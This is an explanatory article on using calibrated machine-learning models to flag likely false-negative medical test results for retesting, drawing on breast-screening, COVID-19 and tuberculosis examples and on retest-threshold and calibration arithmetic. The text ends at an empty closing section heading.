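# Flagging probable false negatives for re-testing: calibrated confidence in medical machine learning

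## What a false-negative flag is and what it needs to know

A false-negative flag is a signal that a particular negative test result may be wrong. The result comes from a first test, which can be a laboratory assay, a human reader or a computer classifier. A second model, the flagging model, then estimates whether that result is more likely than usual to be wrong. If it is, the hospital or laboratory can test the person again, by the same method or another (a retest), or ask someone to re-examine the same image or slide (a second reading).

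Breast screening is a clear example. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram every two years. At Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a woman whose images look normal has no further examination until the next round. Between 2021 and 2023, the hospital also ran the program AISmartDensity on the images. If a woman had a normal mammogram but a score in the top 6.9%, the hospital invited her to join a trial, ScreenTrustMRI, in which half the participants would also have magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the set-up. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports the final results for cancers that surfaced between screenings, had grown past 15 mm or had reached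 the lymph nodes. There were 4.8 such cancers per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without.

The program had no new information about the woman beyond her age and the images that the radiologists had already passed as normal.

### The arithmetic of a negative result

Suppose a laboratory tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
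| Test positive | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Test negative | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, here 80%. Its specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, here 95%. Prevalence is the share of all people tested who have the disease, here 1%. The false negatives are the 20 people in the lower left cell, who have the disease when tested but get a negative result.

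The negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct, here 9,405 of 9,425, or 99.8%. It is this high mostly because the disease is rare. If a test assigned results at random, 99% of its negatives would still be correct in this population. At 10% prevalence, the original test would produce 200 false negatives among 8,750 negative results, so about 1 negative in 44 would be wrong instead of 1 in 471.

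For a single patient the same arithmetic runs from the pre-test probability (the chance of disease before the result) to the post-test probability (the chance after it). It is simplest in odds, the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease:

post-test odds after a negative = pre-test odds × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

The average person in the table has a 1% probability of disease before the test and a 0.21% probability after a negative result. If someone's pre-test probability is 5% and the test detects only half of cases in people like them, a negative result leaves a 2.7% probability, about thirteen times the average, with specificity unchanged. A flagging model is meant to find such people. The formula shows that it has to estimate how likely the person was to have the disease before the test and how likely the test was to miss it in that person. The model can also use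 signs of the disease that the first test or reader missed.

AISmartDensity has a component for each. One network, trained on women without current cancer, learned to separate those who would get a diagnosis within five years from those who stayed healthy. Another learned to rank normal mammograms by how difficult radiologists found them to read, as a measure of how easily a tumour could be hidden. The last learned to tell images with cancer from images without. The hidden-tumour and future-risk components mattered in the trial. For 16 of the 36 cancers that MRI found, one of those two scores was higher than the score for visible signs of cancer.

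Some useful information comes from outside the image, such as a patient's screening history. Blanch, Sala and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Risk Factors on Different Interval Cancer Subtypes*, followed 645,764 women in the Spanish screening programme. Women who had once had a false alarm were almost nine times as likely as others to later have a cancer that radiologists, looking back, could see on a mammogram originally read as normal.

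### Ranking patients and stating a probability

Most classifiers produce a score, and somebody chooses a cut-off that turns it into a yes or a no. The score need not be a probability. AISmartDensity, for example, adds up standardised scores from its components and adjusts for age. Its developers set the cut-off for "very high" at 1.97 because 8% of women in their earlier data scored above that.

Discrimination is how well a model ranks people with the disease above people without it. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the disease actually occurs. Among patients given a 2% risk, about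 2 in 100 should turn out to have the disease. Halving every probability a model produces doesn't change its AUC but ruins its calibration. The paper *Calibration* points out that estimated risks can be unreliable even when discrimination is good, for instance because they are too high for everybody.

People can be miscalibrated too, as the Stockholm trial illustrates. Radiologists grade suspicious findings on a scale called BI-RADS, and grade 3, "probably benign", should mean a chance of cancer below 2% on a mammogram. On the trial's MRI scans, 7 of 54 women with grade 3 had cancer, or 13%. The figure was 63% for grade 4 and 86% for grade 5, so the grades ranked risk correctly, but the risk at grade 3 was several times what the grade is supposed to mean. Salim and colleagues note that the 2% convention is less firmly established for MRI. The women had also been selected for high risk, which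 makes a lesion of the same appearance more likely to be cancer.

Whether calibration matters depends on the decision. A hospital deciding who should get 500 spare MRI appointments only needs to rank patients by risk. *ai identifies interval breast cancer* (2025), a page from the Radiological Society of North America, gives figures for 524 cancers that emerged after negative mammograms. The highest 1% of a model's scores contained 3.6% of them, the highest 10% contained 26.1%, and the highest 20% contained 42.4%. A scheduler can use those figures without knowing any woman's actual risk. But deciding whether a patient's risk justifies a biopsy, or whether the hospital should buy more appointments, requires accurate risk estimates. Miscalibration then leads to systematic over- or undertreatment, according to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024).

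### Why a negative can be wrong

A retest helps only if the cause of the error will be absent the second time.

A false negative is easiest to correct when the cause is a poor sample. *Clinical characteristics of hospitalized patients* (MacKenzie, Hareza and colleagues, 2021) lists the usual reasons for a false-negative COVID-19 test: the patient sheds little virus, the swab collects too little material, someone handles it badly, or it comes from the wrong site. A fresh swab can correct most of these errors. At the University of Chicago's hospital in spring 2020, staff retested inpatients with symptoms after 48 hours unless a specialist had made another diagnosis. Of 1,009 patients who first tested negative and were retested within a week, 40 (about 1 in 25) tested positive. A few may have caught the virus between tests, though the authors think this unlikely because all had symptoms at the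 first test.

Rerunning the same tube can correct a fault in the assay, but it can't fix an inadequate or mislabelled specimen. Both problems require a new sample, because the tube still holds the same inadequate material or the wrong person's blood.

Repeating the same test after a wait can also correct a false negative caused by testing too early. The Chicago data suggest that early testing is not always the cause. Patients with false negatives had had symptoms for a median of 7 days, against 3 for the others, although the difference disappeared after adjustment for other factors. An earlier review that MacKenzie and colleagues cite put the lowest false-negative rate at three days after symptoms began, with higher rates later. For a patient already past that point, waiting longer makes another false negative more likely.

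Other false negatives occur because the test cannot show the disease. Dense breast tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram, and will hide it again on a second mammogram a week later. The retest therefore has to be a different test, such as MRI, which does not lose sensitivity in dense breasts.

If a reader overlooked something visible, a second reading of the existing image may be enough, without the patient coming back. If a classifier made the mistake, the image needs another reader or another model, because most classifiers give the same image the same score every time. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review of programs that read mammograms, includes a study of 9,581 examinations in which the program scored 7 of 68 cancers below a low cut-off. Six of the seven appeared as masses with spiky edges in dense breasts, and radiologists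 know to look for spiky edges.

The best evidence on how common each cause is comes from interval cancers, those diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one, because radiologists can go back to the old images. In *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (2025), Yu and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, reviewed 148 of these cancers. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), Moshina, Larsen and colleagues reviewed 46 in Norway. The Spanish researchers classified 1,012.

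| Series | Longest gap from screen to diagnosis | Plainly visible, missed | Faint signs | No sign at screening, visible at diagnosis | Never visible on a mammogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 12 months | 17% | 48% | 6% | 24% |
| Moshina and colleagues | 24 months | 17% | 41% | 41% (with the next column) | |
| Blanch and colleagues | 30 months | 23% | 17% | 48% | 11% |

Technical faults account for the remaining 5% in the American series. Oversight explains only a minority of cases in every series, so a programme that responded to flags only with second readings would fail to find a large share of these cancers. The faint signs are harder to classify, because reviewers who know that a cancer was there will see more than a radiologist doing routine screening.

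Radiologists use "false negative" more narrowly in these reviews, for cancers they could plainly see in hindsight. The broader definition also includes tumours that were present but invisible, even though nobody made a mistake, but not tumours that started growing after the screen. Radiologists often cannot distinguish these last two groups from the old image, but the time of diagnosis gives a hint. In Norway, 17 of the 19 cancers with no sign at screening were found in the second year, and in Spain only a fifth of the comparable group were found in the first. The long follow-up in those two countries probably explains much of the gap between their figures and the American 6%. With such long follow-up, a model that predicts later cancers well may be finding missed disease, future disease or both, and an MRI scan this month can help only with disease already present.

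### A classifier that marks its own doubtful cases, and a model that checks someone else's

Flagging systems come in two designs. In one, the classifier that gives the first result also marks the cases in which it is uncertain. Suppose a program reads pathology slides and counts a score of 0.5 or more as cancer. A slide that scores 0.46 is negative, but the program can withhold the result (abstention) or pass the slide to a pathologist (deferral). This design takes little extra work because the classifier already produces the score. However, it misses confident mistakes. If a slide with cancer scores 0.02, the program can't distinguish it from a healthy slide, and flagging scores near the cut-off won't catch it.

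In the other design, a separate model checks negatives that came from a person, a laboratory or another model. AISmartDensity does this for radiologists. The Chicago researchers did not build a working system, but they identified information that one could use to check a laboratory test. Among patients with a first negative, the odds that it was false were about 10 times as high after known contact with a COVID-19 case, 8 times as high with loss of smell or taste, and 3 times as high with a raised level of the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase. A separate model is attractive because it can use information like this, which does not come from the swab. The study had only 40 false negatives, so the estimates are imprecise (the interval for loss of smell or taste runs from 1.4 to 50), and the three factors are candidates for a model, not yet a usable set of weights.

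A separate model that looks at the same image as the first reader has less to add. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers women with previous breast surgery or biopsy markers. Of 18 false-negative screens, the tool gave 8 a low score and marked the site of the cancer in only 3.

The designs also have to be calibrated for different groups: everyone tested, if the classifier gives the first result, or only those who tested negative, if the model checks negatives. In the table of 10,000 people, a model that assigned everyone a 1% risk would be right on average for the whole group but nearly five times too high for those who tested negative.

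### From the flag to the patient

After a negative result, a model estimates the probability that the result is wrong and flags it if that probability is above a threshold. The flag prompts a retest or second reading, which benefits the patient only if it leads to a change in care that improves the outcome. The threshold should be the post-test probability above which a retest can be expected to do more good than harm, though in practice it is often set by the number of retests a service can provide. The threshold determines the flag rate, which is the share of negatives flagged. The yield is the share of flagged results that prove to be false negatives.

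A flagging system can fail at any step. In the interim report on the Stockholm trial, 4,103 women had a very high score, but 282 of them never got an invitation because image processing was delayed. Improving the model's AUC would not have fixed this. Of the 3,821 women who were invited, 34% accepted, and 84% of those assigned to MRI had the scan. At these rates, only about 27% of the flagged women would have been scanned even if the trial had assigned MRI to every participant. Ordinary care might do better, since a trial invitation asks people to accept random assignment as well as a scan.

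The follow-up also has to suit what the flag can reliably show. UCLA Health's *AI could help improve early detection of interval breast cancers* (2025) reports that, in the American series, the program flagged 69% of the mammograms from women whose cancers were invisible on them, but marked the actual cancer only 22% of the time. The series included only women who had cancer, so the 69% does not show how many healthy women the same cut-off would flag. Even taken at face value, the 69% would be of little use to a radiologist rechecking the marked spot. An MRI scan of the whole breast does not depend on the mark being in the right place.

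Retests can also end without an answer. Of the 559 women who had MRI, 95 had a finding that called for further work-up. Doctors had not obtained a biopsy in 24 of these women, in most cases because they could not find the lesion again on ultrasound, and these women went on to repeat scans. The 36 confirmed cancers led to treatment, the first step at which a flag affects a patient's health. Gudmundsson (2026) reports in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* that, according to the trial's researchers, only longer follow-up can settle whether earlier detection affects deaths from breast cancer.

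## When a negative result is worth repeating

To decide which negative results justify a retest, a service has to calculate the patient's post-test probability and the threshold to compare it with.

### The probability that remains after a negative

Written as a probability instead of odds, the formula for a negative result is:

p = (1 − Se)π ÷ [(1 − Se)π + Sp(1 − π)]

Here π is the pre-test probability, Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity of the first test, and p is the post-test probability. The numerator is the share of similar patients who have the disease and test negative. The denominator adds the healthy patients who test negative.

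Two patients both test negative on a test with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The first has typical symptoms and a pre-test probability of 30%. Of 1,000 patients like this one, 300 have the disease and the test misses 60 of them, while 693 of the 700 healthy patients correctly test negative. So 60 of the 753 negative results, or 8.0%, are wrong. The second patient has no symptoms and a pre-test probability of 2%. Of 1,000 such patients, 20 have the disease, the test misses 4 of them, and about 970 healthy patients test negative. The second patient's probability of having the disease is therefore 0.41%, about a twentieth of the first patient's.

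Sensitivity can differ between patients as well. *Machine learning augmented diagnostic testing to identify sources of variability* (2024) describes a model that estimates the risk of tuberculosis in cattle herds from past testing records. Using that risk to reinterpret the standard skin test raised the share of infected herds detected by more than 16 percentage points, with no loss of specificity. Some factors indicated a higher risk of undetected infection, including effects linked to the veterinary practice that did the testing.

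### The retest threshold

Suppose a hospital can offer a second test with sensitivity Se2 and specificity Sp2. Each retest costs C, which covers money, staff time and the patient's discomfort. If the patient has the disease, the retest finds it with probability Se2, and finding it brings a benefit B. If the patient is healthy, the retest raises a false alarm with probability 1 − Sp2, and a false alarm does harm H. The retest is worthwhile if

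p × Se2 × B > C + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp2) × H

Solving for p gives the retest threshold:

p > [C + (1 − Sp2)H] ÷ [Se2 × B + (1 − Sp2)H]

Suppose we count 100 units for finding a missed case, and subtract 1 unit for each retest and 5 for each false alarm. If the second test is as accurate as the first, the threshold for retesting is 1.05 ÷ 80.05, or about 1.3%. A retest is therefore worthwhile for the patient at 8.0%, with an expected gain of 5.3 units, but not for the patient at 0.41%, with an expected loss of 0.7 units.

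Choosing B, C and H is the hard part, although only their ratios matter. Doubling the benefit roughly halves the threshold, to 0.66%. Making a false alarm ten times as harmful raises the threshold only to 1.9%, because a test with 99% specificity produces few false alarms. At 90% specificity, the same change would raise it to 7.1%. If finding the disease would change nothing in the patient's care, B is close to zero and no probability of disease justifies a retest.

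This way of reasoning comes from *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980). Pauker and Kassirer considered a doctor who can treat a patient, test first, or do neither, and derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Testing makes sense only between the two, where the result can change what the doctor does.

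The retest threshold is the testing threshold for a patient who has already had one negative result, with the cost of the test added. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* that the usual formulas leave that cost out, and that a costly or harmful test may still not be worth doing just above the testing threshold. In the worked example, leaving out the cost would lower the retest threshold from 1.3% to 0.06%, and the second patient would also qualify for a retest.

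De Rooij and colleagues also give a treatment threshold for a doctor who has no further test to offer. It is the harm of treating a healthy person divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of treating a sick one. If a false alarm in the example means unnecessary treatment, the threshold is 5 ÷ 105, or 4.8%. Above a disease probability of about 16%, treating at once is therefore better than retesting. Above about 20%, a retest would be pointless even if it had no drawbacks, because a second negative would still leave the probability above 4.8%.

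*Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* applies the upper limit to patients in Uganda who had HIV, suspected tuberculosis and a negative sputum smear. The retest was Xpert, a rapid molecular test. For a patient above the limit, a negative Xpert result does not change the decision to treat. A flag on such a patient is a reason to start treatment or look for a more sensitive test.

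Doctors often act on thresholds far from the calculated ones. In the tuberculosis studies that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed, the calculated treatment threshold was around 2% to 3%, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. One likely reason is that doctors give more weight to a death caused by unnecessary treatment than to one from untreated disease. Among 28 health professionals in Rwanda, including cost and regret in the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still well below their intuitive answer of 52.5%.

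The right threshold also depends on how ill the patient is. In a South African study, clinicians decided whether to test or treat hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. Their answers implied a testing threshold of 8.2% for a stable inpatient and 0.08% for an unstable one. A single retest threshold would therefore not suit both.

### What a wrong probability does

Suppose a patient's true probability of disease after a negative result is 2%, but the flagging model estimates 0.5%. With a threshold of 1.3%, the patient gets no retest. Among 1,000 such patients, 20 have the disease, and a retest would have found 16 of them. After accounting for costs and false alarms, the hospital gives up about 550 units of benefit. In the reverse mistake, the model estimates 2% for 1,000 patients whose true probability is 0.5%, and the hospital does 1,000 retests to find 4 cases, at a net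 loss of about 650 units.

If a model estimates a 4% probability of disease for a patient whose true probability is 8%, the decision to retest is the same, because both are above the threshold of about 1.3%. An error changes the decision only when it moves a patient across that threshold. Accuracy around 1.3% therefore matters far more for retesting than distinguishing 6% from 9%.

Miscalibration at higher probabilities can also lead to wrong treatment decisions. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* gives the example of infections in patients on peritoneal dialysis, which cleans the blood through a catheter in the abdomen. If a model puts the risk of treatment failure at 60% when it is really 30%, doctors may remove the catheter unnecessarily, and the patient may permanently lose this form of dialysis. If the model puts the risk at 20% when it is really 50%, doctors may wait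 too long to remove the catheter.

### When the second test misses for the same reason

The calculation so far assumes that the second test finds 80% of the cases the first one missed, the same share it finds among all patients with the disease. That is true only if the two tests' errors are independent. *False Negative Mitigation in Group Testing for COVID-19 Screening* explicitly assumes this when it calculates that repeating a test with 80% sensitivity raises the sensitivity to 96%. But the patients a test misses are not a random sample of those with the disease.

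Suppose 100 patients have a disease, and 75 of them have high levels of whatever the test measures. The test detects 72 of these, but only 8 of the other 25. Its overall sensitivity is 80%, and it misses 3 patients from the first group and 17 from the second. If the hospital retests these 20 patients and the test performs as well in each group as it did before, it will find nearly all of the 3 but only about 5 of the 17. The repeat test therefore detects only about 40% of the missed patients, half the test's overall sensitivity.

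Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, express this dependence as a correlation between the two results among people with the disease, where zero means that the errors are independent. They calculate that two tests with 90% sensitivity together detect 99.0% of cases at a correlation of zero, 94.5% at 0.5, and 92.2% at 0.75. The overall decline is modest because the first test alone finds most of the cases, but the decline is steep among the cases it misses. Of every 10 missed cases, the second test finds 9 at a correlation of zero, 4.5 at 0.5, and little more than 2 at 0.75. When both tests have the same sensitivity, Se, the second test detects a fraction Se × (1 − correlation) of the cases that the first one misses.

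The worked example changes as follows, with the second test's specificity held at 99%.

| Share of missed cases the retest finds | Retest threshold | Patient at 8.0% | Patient at 2% | Patient at 0.41% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (independent errors) | 1.3% | Retest | Retest | No retest |
| 40% (correlation 0.5) | 2.6% | Retest | No retest | No retest |
| 20% (correlation 0.75) | 5.2% | Retest | No retest | No retest |
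| 10% | 10.4% | No retest | No retest | No retest |

Retesting the patient at 8.0% is worthwhile if the second test finds at least about 13% of missed cases, but at 2% it has to find at least 52%. A hospital that used the published sensitivity would therefore waste retests mostly on patients just above the threshold calculated from that figure.

Data on real repeat tests are thin. Fanshawe and colleagues analysed repeat stool tests for hidden blood, which doctors use to decide who needs investigation for bowel cancer. The first test missed 1 of 10 cancers, and the repeat missed it too, but one missed cancer is far too few to estimate how often a repeat would help. The data on people without cancer are better. The first test was falsely positive in 10% of them, but the repeat was falsely positive in only 4% of those who had first tested negative. Because the two results are dependent, repeating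 a negative test produces fewer false positives than it would if they were independent.

*Intensified Tuberculosis Case-Finding in HIV-Positive Adults Managed at Ethiopian Health Centers* reports that Xpert detected 57.4% of tuberculosis cases from one sputum sample and 67.6% from two. The second sample found about 24% of the cases the first had missed. It would have found 57% of them if errors on the two samples were independent. The 24% is a rough figure because the difference between one sample and two was not statistically significant.

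The obvious remedy is a different kind of test. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* recommends one for confirming positive results, because the same test repeated under the same conditions may not be an independent observation. That reasoning applies equally to negatives. The new test also has to work on a different principle, since tests that work on similar principles tend to make the same mistakes, according to *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*. Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, likewise note that if two tests are positively dependent, the second is less sensitive among people who tested negative on the first, even when the tests are different products.

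The reason a model flags a patient therefore matters as well as the probability of a false negative. Some patients have a high probability because they were already likely to have the disease, and repeating the same test may be reasonable for them. For others, the probability is high because the first test works badly in people like them, and a repeat is most likely to fail in these patients. In the example of 100 patients, a model that picked out the hard group would send them to repeat a test that detects only 32% of cases in that group.

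### Fixed capacity or a probability cut-off

A service with a fixed number of retests, like the hospital with 500 spare MRI appointments, can skip much of this arithmetic. The expected gain from a retest rises with the probability of disease, so a service that can scan 7% of the women with negative mammograms should choose those with the highest scores. Recalibrating the model would not change who gets a scan.

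Better ranking does help. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* compares two models used to choose which patients get help avoiding readmission to hospital. Staff had limited time and saw about the same number of patients with either model. The model with an AUC of 0.85 correctly predicted many more readmissions than the one with an AUC of 0.73, and it led to larger expected savings.

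Services also have a practical reason to rely on ranking. Calibrating a flagging model requires knowing how many negatives are wrong, and most services check very few negatives. The extra testing is hard to justify if calibration will not change any decision.

A hospital can decide whom to retest first by ranking patients' scores only if finding the disease would benefit each patient about equally. Suppose one patient has a 3% probability of disease and would gain 100 units if doctors found it, while a younger patient has a 2% probability and would gain 200. The younger patient should go first, because their expected gain is 4 units rather than 3, but the hospital can't work that out from the order of their scores. It needs the probabilities, or at least the ratio between them.

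A ranking also doesn't show where to stop. The top 7% may include patients well below the retest threshold, or leave out hundreds who are above it. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, calculate how much a shortage of resources reduces a model's net benefit, which weighs cases found against false alarms. In their example, a hospital has only three free intensive care beds, and the shortage changes the best way to allocate them. The hospital can recover some of the lost benefit by converting surgical beds for very high-risk patients, but each false positive then does more harm.

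A fixed share is also difficult to maintain. A laboratory can't wait until the end of the year to see which samples were in the top 7%, so it has to choose a cut-off score from past data. The share flagged then changes as the mix of patients changes. The cut-off for AISmartDensity selected 8% of women in the developers' earlier data and 6.9% in the Stockholm trial.

Calibration is essential when the cut-off is a probability derived from costs and benefits. *Calibration* compares two British models that estimate the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using a validation study of 2 million patients. Their AUCs were almost identical, at 0.771 for the first model and 0.776 for the second. With a cut-off of 20% risk, the first model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, while the second, which overestimated risk, would select 206.

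Using one cut-off at several hospitals causes a similar problem. Suppose developers train a model where 10% of tested patients have the disease, and a second hospital uses it where only 2% do. If the model's inputs don't account for the difference, its odds at the second hospital are about five times too high. A stated 2% then means about 0.4%, and the hospital retests many patients whose true probability is below the cut-off. To avoid needing a common scale, each hospital could flag its own top 7% instead. But then a patient with a 1% probability might get a retest at the low-risk hospital while one with 3% doesn't get one at the other.

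Calibration also matters when a clinician combines the model's output with information that was not in its input. Suppose the patient mentions a symptom that is twice as common in people with the disease as in people without it, which doubles the odds of disease. If the model gave a probability of 0.5%, the updated probability is 1.0%, still too low for a retest. If the true probability was 2%, the updated figure should be 3.9%. An uncalibrated score such as 1.97 is even less useful, because the clinician has no rule for converting it to odds that can be doubled.

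Donnat, Kreindler and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Hierarchical Network for Combining Heterogeneous Data Sources in Medical Diagnoses*, built this kind of updating into a model for home COVID-19 antibody tests, partly to flag possible false negatives for retesting. The model multiplies the odds implied by a person's risk factors by the evidence from the test and from 14 symptoms. In simulations, the combination was always more accurate than the test alone, and it helped most when the test was poor. However, the researchers generated the simulated data from the model's own assumptions, including that a test is equally likely to miss an infected person with symptoms and one without. That assumption is doubtful, because they also report that the tests' sensitivity can be as low as 70% in people without symptoms. If the assumption is wrong, the model will underestimate the chance of a false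 negative in infected people who feel well.

Calibration matters whenever a patient is told her predicted risk. *Calibration* gives the example of fertility treatment, where an inflated chance of a live birth gives couples false hope even if the model ranks them well. After a negative test, the danger is more often false reassurance. A woman might decline an MRI scan if she hears that her risk is 0.5% but accept it at 2%. Her doctor could instead tell her only that her score is in the top 7%, which is true whether or not the model is calibrated, but she would not learn whether her risk is 1 in 20 or 1 in 2,000.

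## Measuring calibration where the missed cases are

Every measure of calibration compares a model's probabilities with patients' actual disease status, so the examples here assume that the service has checked whether its negative results were correct.

### The measures

In the formulas below, p is the model's predicted probability that a patient has the disease, and y is 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not.

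The simplest measure is the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio. It divides the number of patients who have the disease by the number the model predicted, which is the sum of its probabilities:

O:E = sum of y ÷ sum of p

An observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio above 1 means that the model underestimates risk. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* uses ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, as an example. Of 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour, 23% more than ADNEX predicted, so its O:E ratio was 1.23.

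The calibration intercept measures the same kind of error in log odds, where logit(p) = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]. An analyst fits the model

logit(probability that y = 1) = a + logit(p)

and the ideal value of a is 0. If a is positive, the true odds are e^a times the stated odds. The intercept for ADNEX was 0.81, so the odds of cancer were about 2.2 times as high as stated. The O:E ratio looks much milder because almost half the women had cancer, and a probability that is already near 100% has little room to rise. If the same shift applied to a woman with a stated risk of 2%, her true risk would be 4.4%. When a disease is rare, the two measures nearly agree.

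The calibration slope shows whether the predictions are spread out correctly. It is b in

logit(probability that y = 1) = a + b × logit(p)

and should be 1. A slope below 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme, usually because the model has learned chance patterns in its training data. Suppose the slope is 0.7 and the model is right at 1%. A stated 5% then means 3.1%, and a stated 0.2% means 0.32%. A slope above 1 means that the probabilities are too close to the average.

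Analysts should take the intercept from the first formula, because a means something else when b can vary, which can confuse readers. For example, *A local outpatient practice-level prediction model for short-term psychiatric emergency presentation* (Havlik, Tyrrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicted which patients of a Montana psychiatry practice would go to an emergency department for psychiatric reasons within 30 days. Such a visit followed 2.1% of the predictions. The paper reports an intercept of 1.08 and a slope of 1.36. If the intercept came from the first formula, the stated odds would be nearly three times too low. But the average prediction was about 2%, close to the true rate, so the intercept probably comes from the second formula. If so, a stated risk of 2% corresponded to a true risk of about 1.5%, and a stated risk of 13% to about 18%. The paper describes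 the errors at higher probabilities as overconfidence, but a slope above 1 suggests underconfidence.

A smoothed calibration curve can show errors that an intercept and a slope miss. It uses a method such as local regression to plot the disease rate against the predicted probability, and a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. An older version sorts patients into ten equal groups by predicted risk and plots one point for each. This is too coarse for a flagging model, because if a service flags the top 7% of negatives, they all fall in one group. The usual axes, from 0 to 100%, also make the relevant part hard to see, since a retest threshold of 1.3% lies almost in the corner. An axis that stops at 10%, or a logarithmic one, would show it more clearly.

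Two other summaries are common in machine learning. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², so lower is better, and it reflects both calibration and discrimination. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts patients into groups by predicted probability and averages the gaps between prediction and outcome:

ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of patients) × |average p − disease rate|

### How a fivefold error can look negligible

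Suppose 10,000 people test negative and 100 of them (1%) have the disease. A flagging model gives each of the 10,000 a 0.2% probability of having it.

| Measure | Everyone gets 0.2% | Everyone gets the correct average, 1% |
|---|---|---|
| O:E ratio | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Calibration intercept | 1.62 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.008 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.00996 | 0.00990 |

The model understates the risk fivefold but has an ECE of only 0.008, because ECE measures the gap in absolute terms. A model that predicted 50% when the truth was 50.8% would have the same ECE. *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease*, a review, treats an ECE above 0.10 as unsafe and labels models with values of 0.022 to 0.031 "well calibrated". Such cut-offs can't detect understated risk among negatives with a 1% miss rate, since even a model that gave everyone a probability of zero would have an ECE of only 0.01.

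The ECE also gives little weight to small groups. If a model is perfectly calibrated on 93% of negatives but gives each of the other 7% a 5% chance of being a false negative when the true rate is 2%, its ECE is 0.002, even though those 7% may be the only patients it flags.

The Brier score is hardly better here. The fivefold error makes it less than 1% worse, because the score depends mostly on how rare the disease is. A model that gives everyone the average risk scores 0.25 if half the patients have the disease and 0.0099 if 1% do. Havlik and colleagues' Brier score of 0.017 is therefore less impressive than it looks, since giving everyone a risk of 2.1% would score 0.020. The log loss, which averages −ln of the probability that the model gave to what happened, is more sensitive to errors at low probabilities. In the example, it rises by about 15%, from 0.056 to 0.064.

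These measures can also rank models differently. *A hierarchical machine learning model for predicting self-harm and suicidal behaviour* compares four models for hospital patients with schizophrenia. The hierarchical model had the second-best Brier score, 0.141, but the worst ECE, 0.118. Its slope was 2.69, which means its probabilities were far too close to the average. On Brier score alone, it would still rank above a model with a lower ECE and a slope of 1.49.

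Some studies report a Hosmer–Lemeshow test instead, which checks whether the gaps between predicted and observed rates are larger than chance would produce. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* calls it outdated. The test can easily miss serious miscalibration in a small study and can detect trivial errors in a very large one, and its p-value does not show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low.

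### Which level of calibration a retest threshold requires

Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, distinguish four levels, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | What has to be true | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average prediction equals the disease rate | Everyone may get the same probability |
| Weak | The intercept is 0 and the slope is 1 | The curve may leave the diagonal, including at the threshold |
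| Moderate | Of patients given any probability, that share have the disease | Patients given the same probability may differ in true risk |
| Strong | The probability is right for every combination of the model's inputs | Information outside the model may still change the risk |

A model can reach weak calibration simply because of how analysts fit it. In one simulation, Van Calster and colleagues fit a model that left out an important interaction, in which the effect of one predictor depended on another. The model's calibration intercept and slope were still perfect on the data used to fit it, and only the smoothed calibration curve showed the error.

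Strong calibration is out of reach in practice. In another simulation, Van Calster and colleagues used four predictors with three possible values each, which gives 81 combinations. They fitted the correct type of model to 10,000 patients and checked it on 10,000 more, but the predictions for individual combinations were still off. The predictions were close to perfect only with 10 million patients in each group. A real flagging model may have hundreds of inputs, many of them continuous.

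A retest decision requires moderate calibration only near the threshold. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* defines a model as calibrated at a risk r if a share r of the patients with that predicted risk have the disease. With a single threshold t, calibration at t is enough if true risk rises with predicted risk, because patients at any predicted risk above t then have an average true risk above t. A hospital with different thresholds for stable and unstable patients, or for different retests, needs the model to be calibrated at each threshold.

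Even at the right threshold, a moderately calibrated model can lead to wrong decisions for particular groups. Suppose a model predicts a 2% risk for each of 1,000 women, half of whom have dense breasts. If the true risk is 3.5% in women with dense breasts and 0.5% in the others, the model is right on average, but at a threshold of 1.3%, only the women with dense breasts should be retested. Analysts can look for such errors by drawing separate calibration curves for a few important groups. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* does this for ADNEX by menopausal status.

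### Checking the negatives alone

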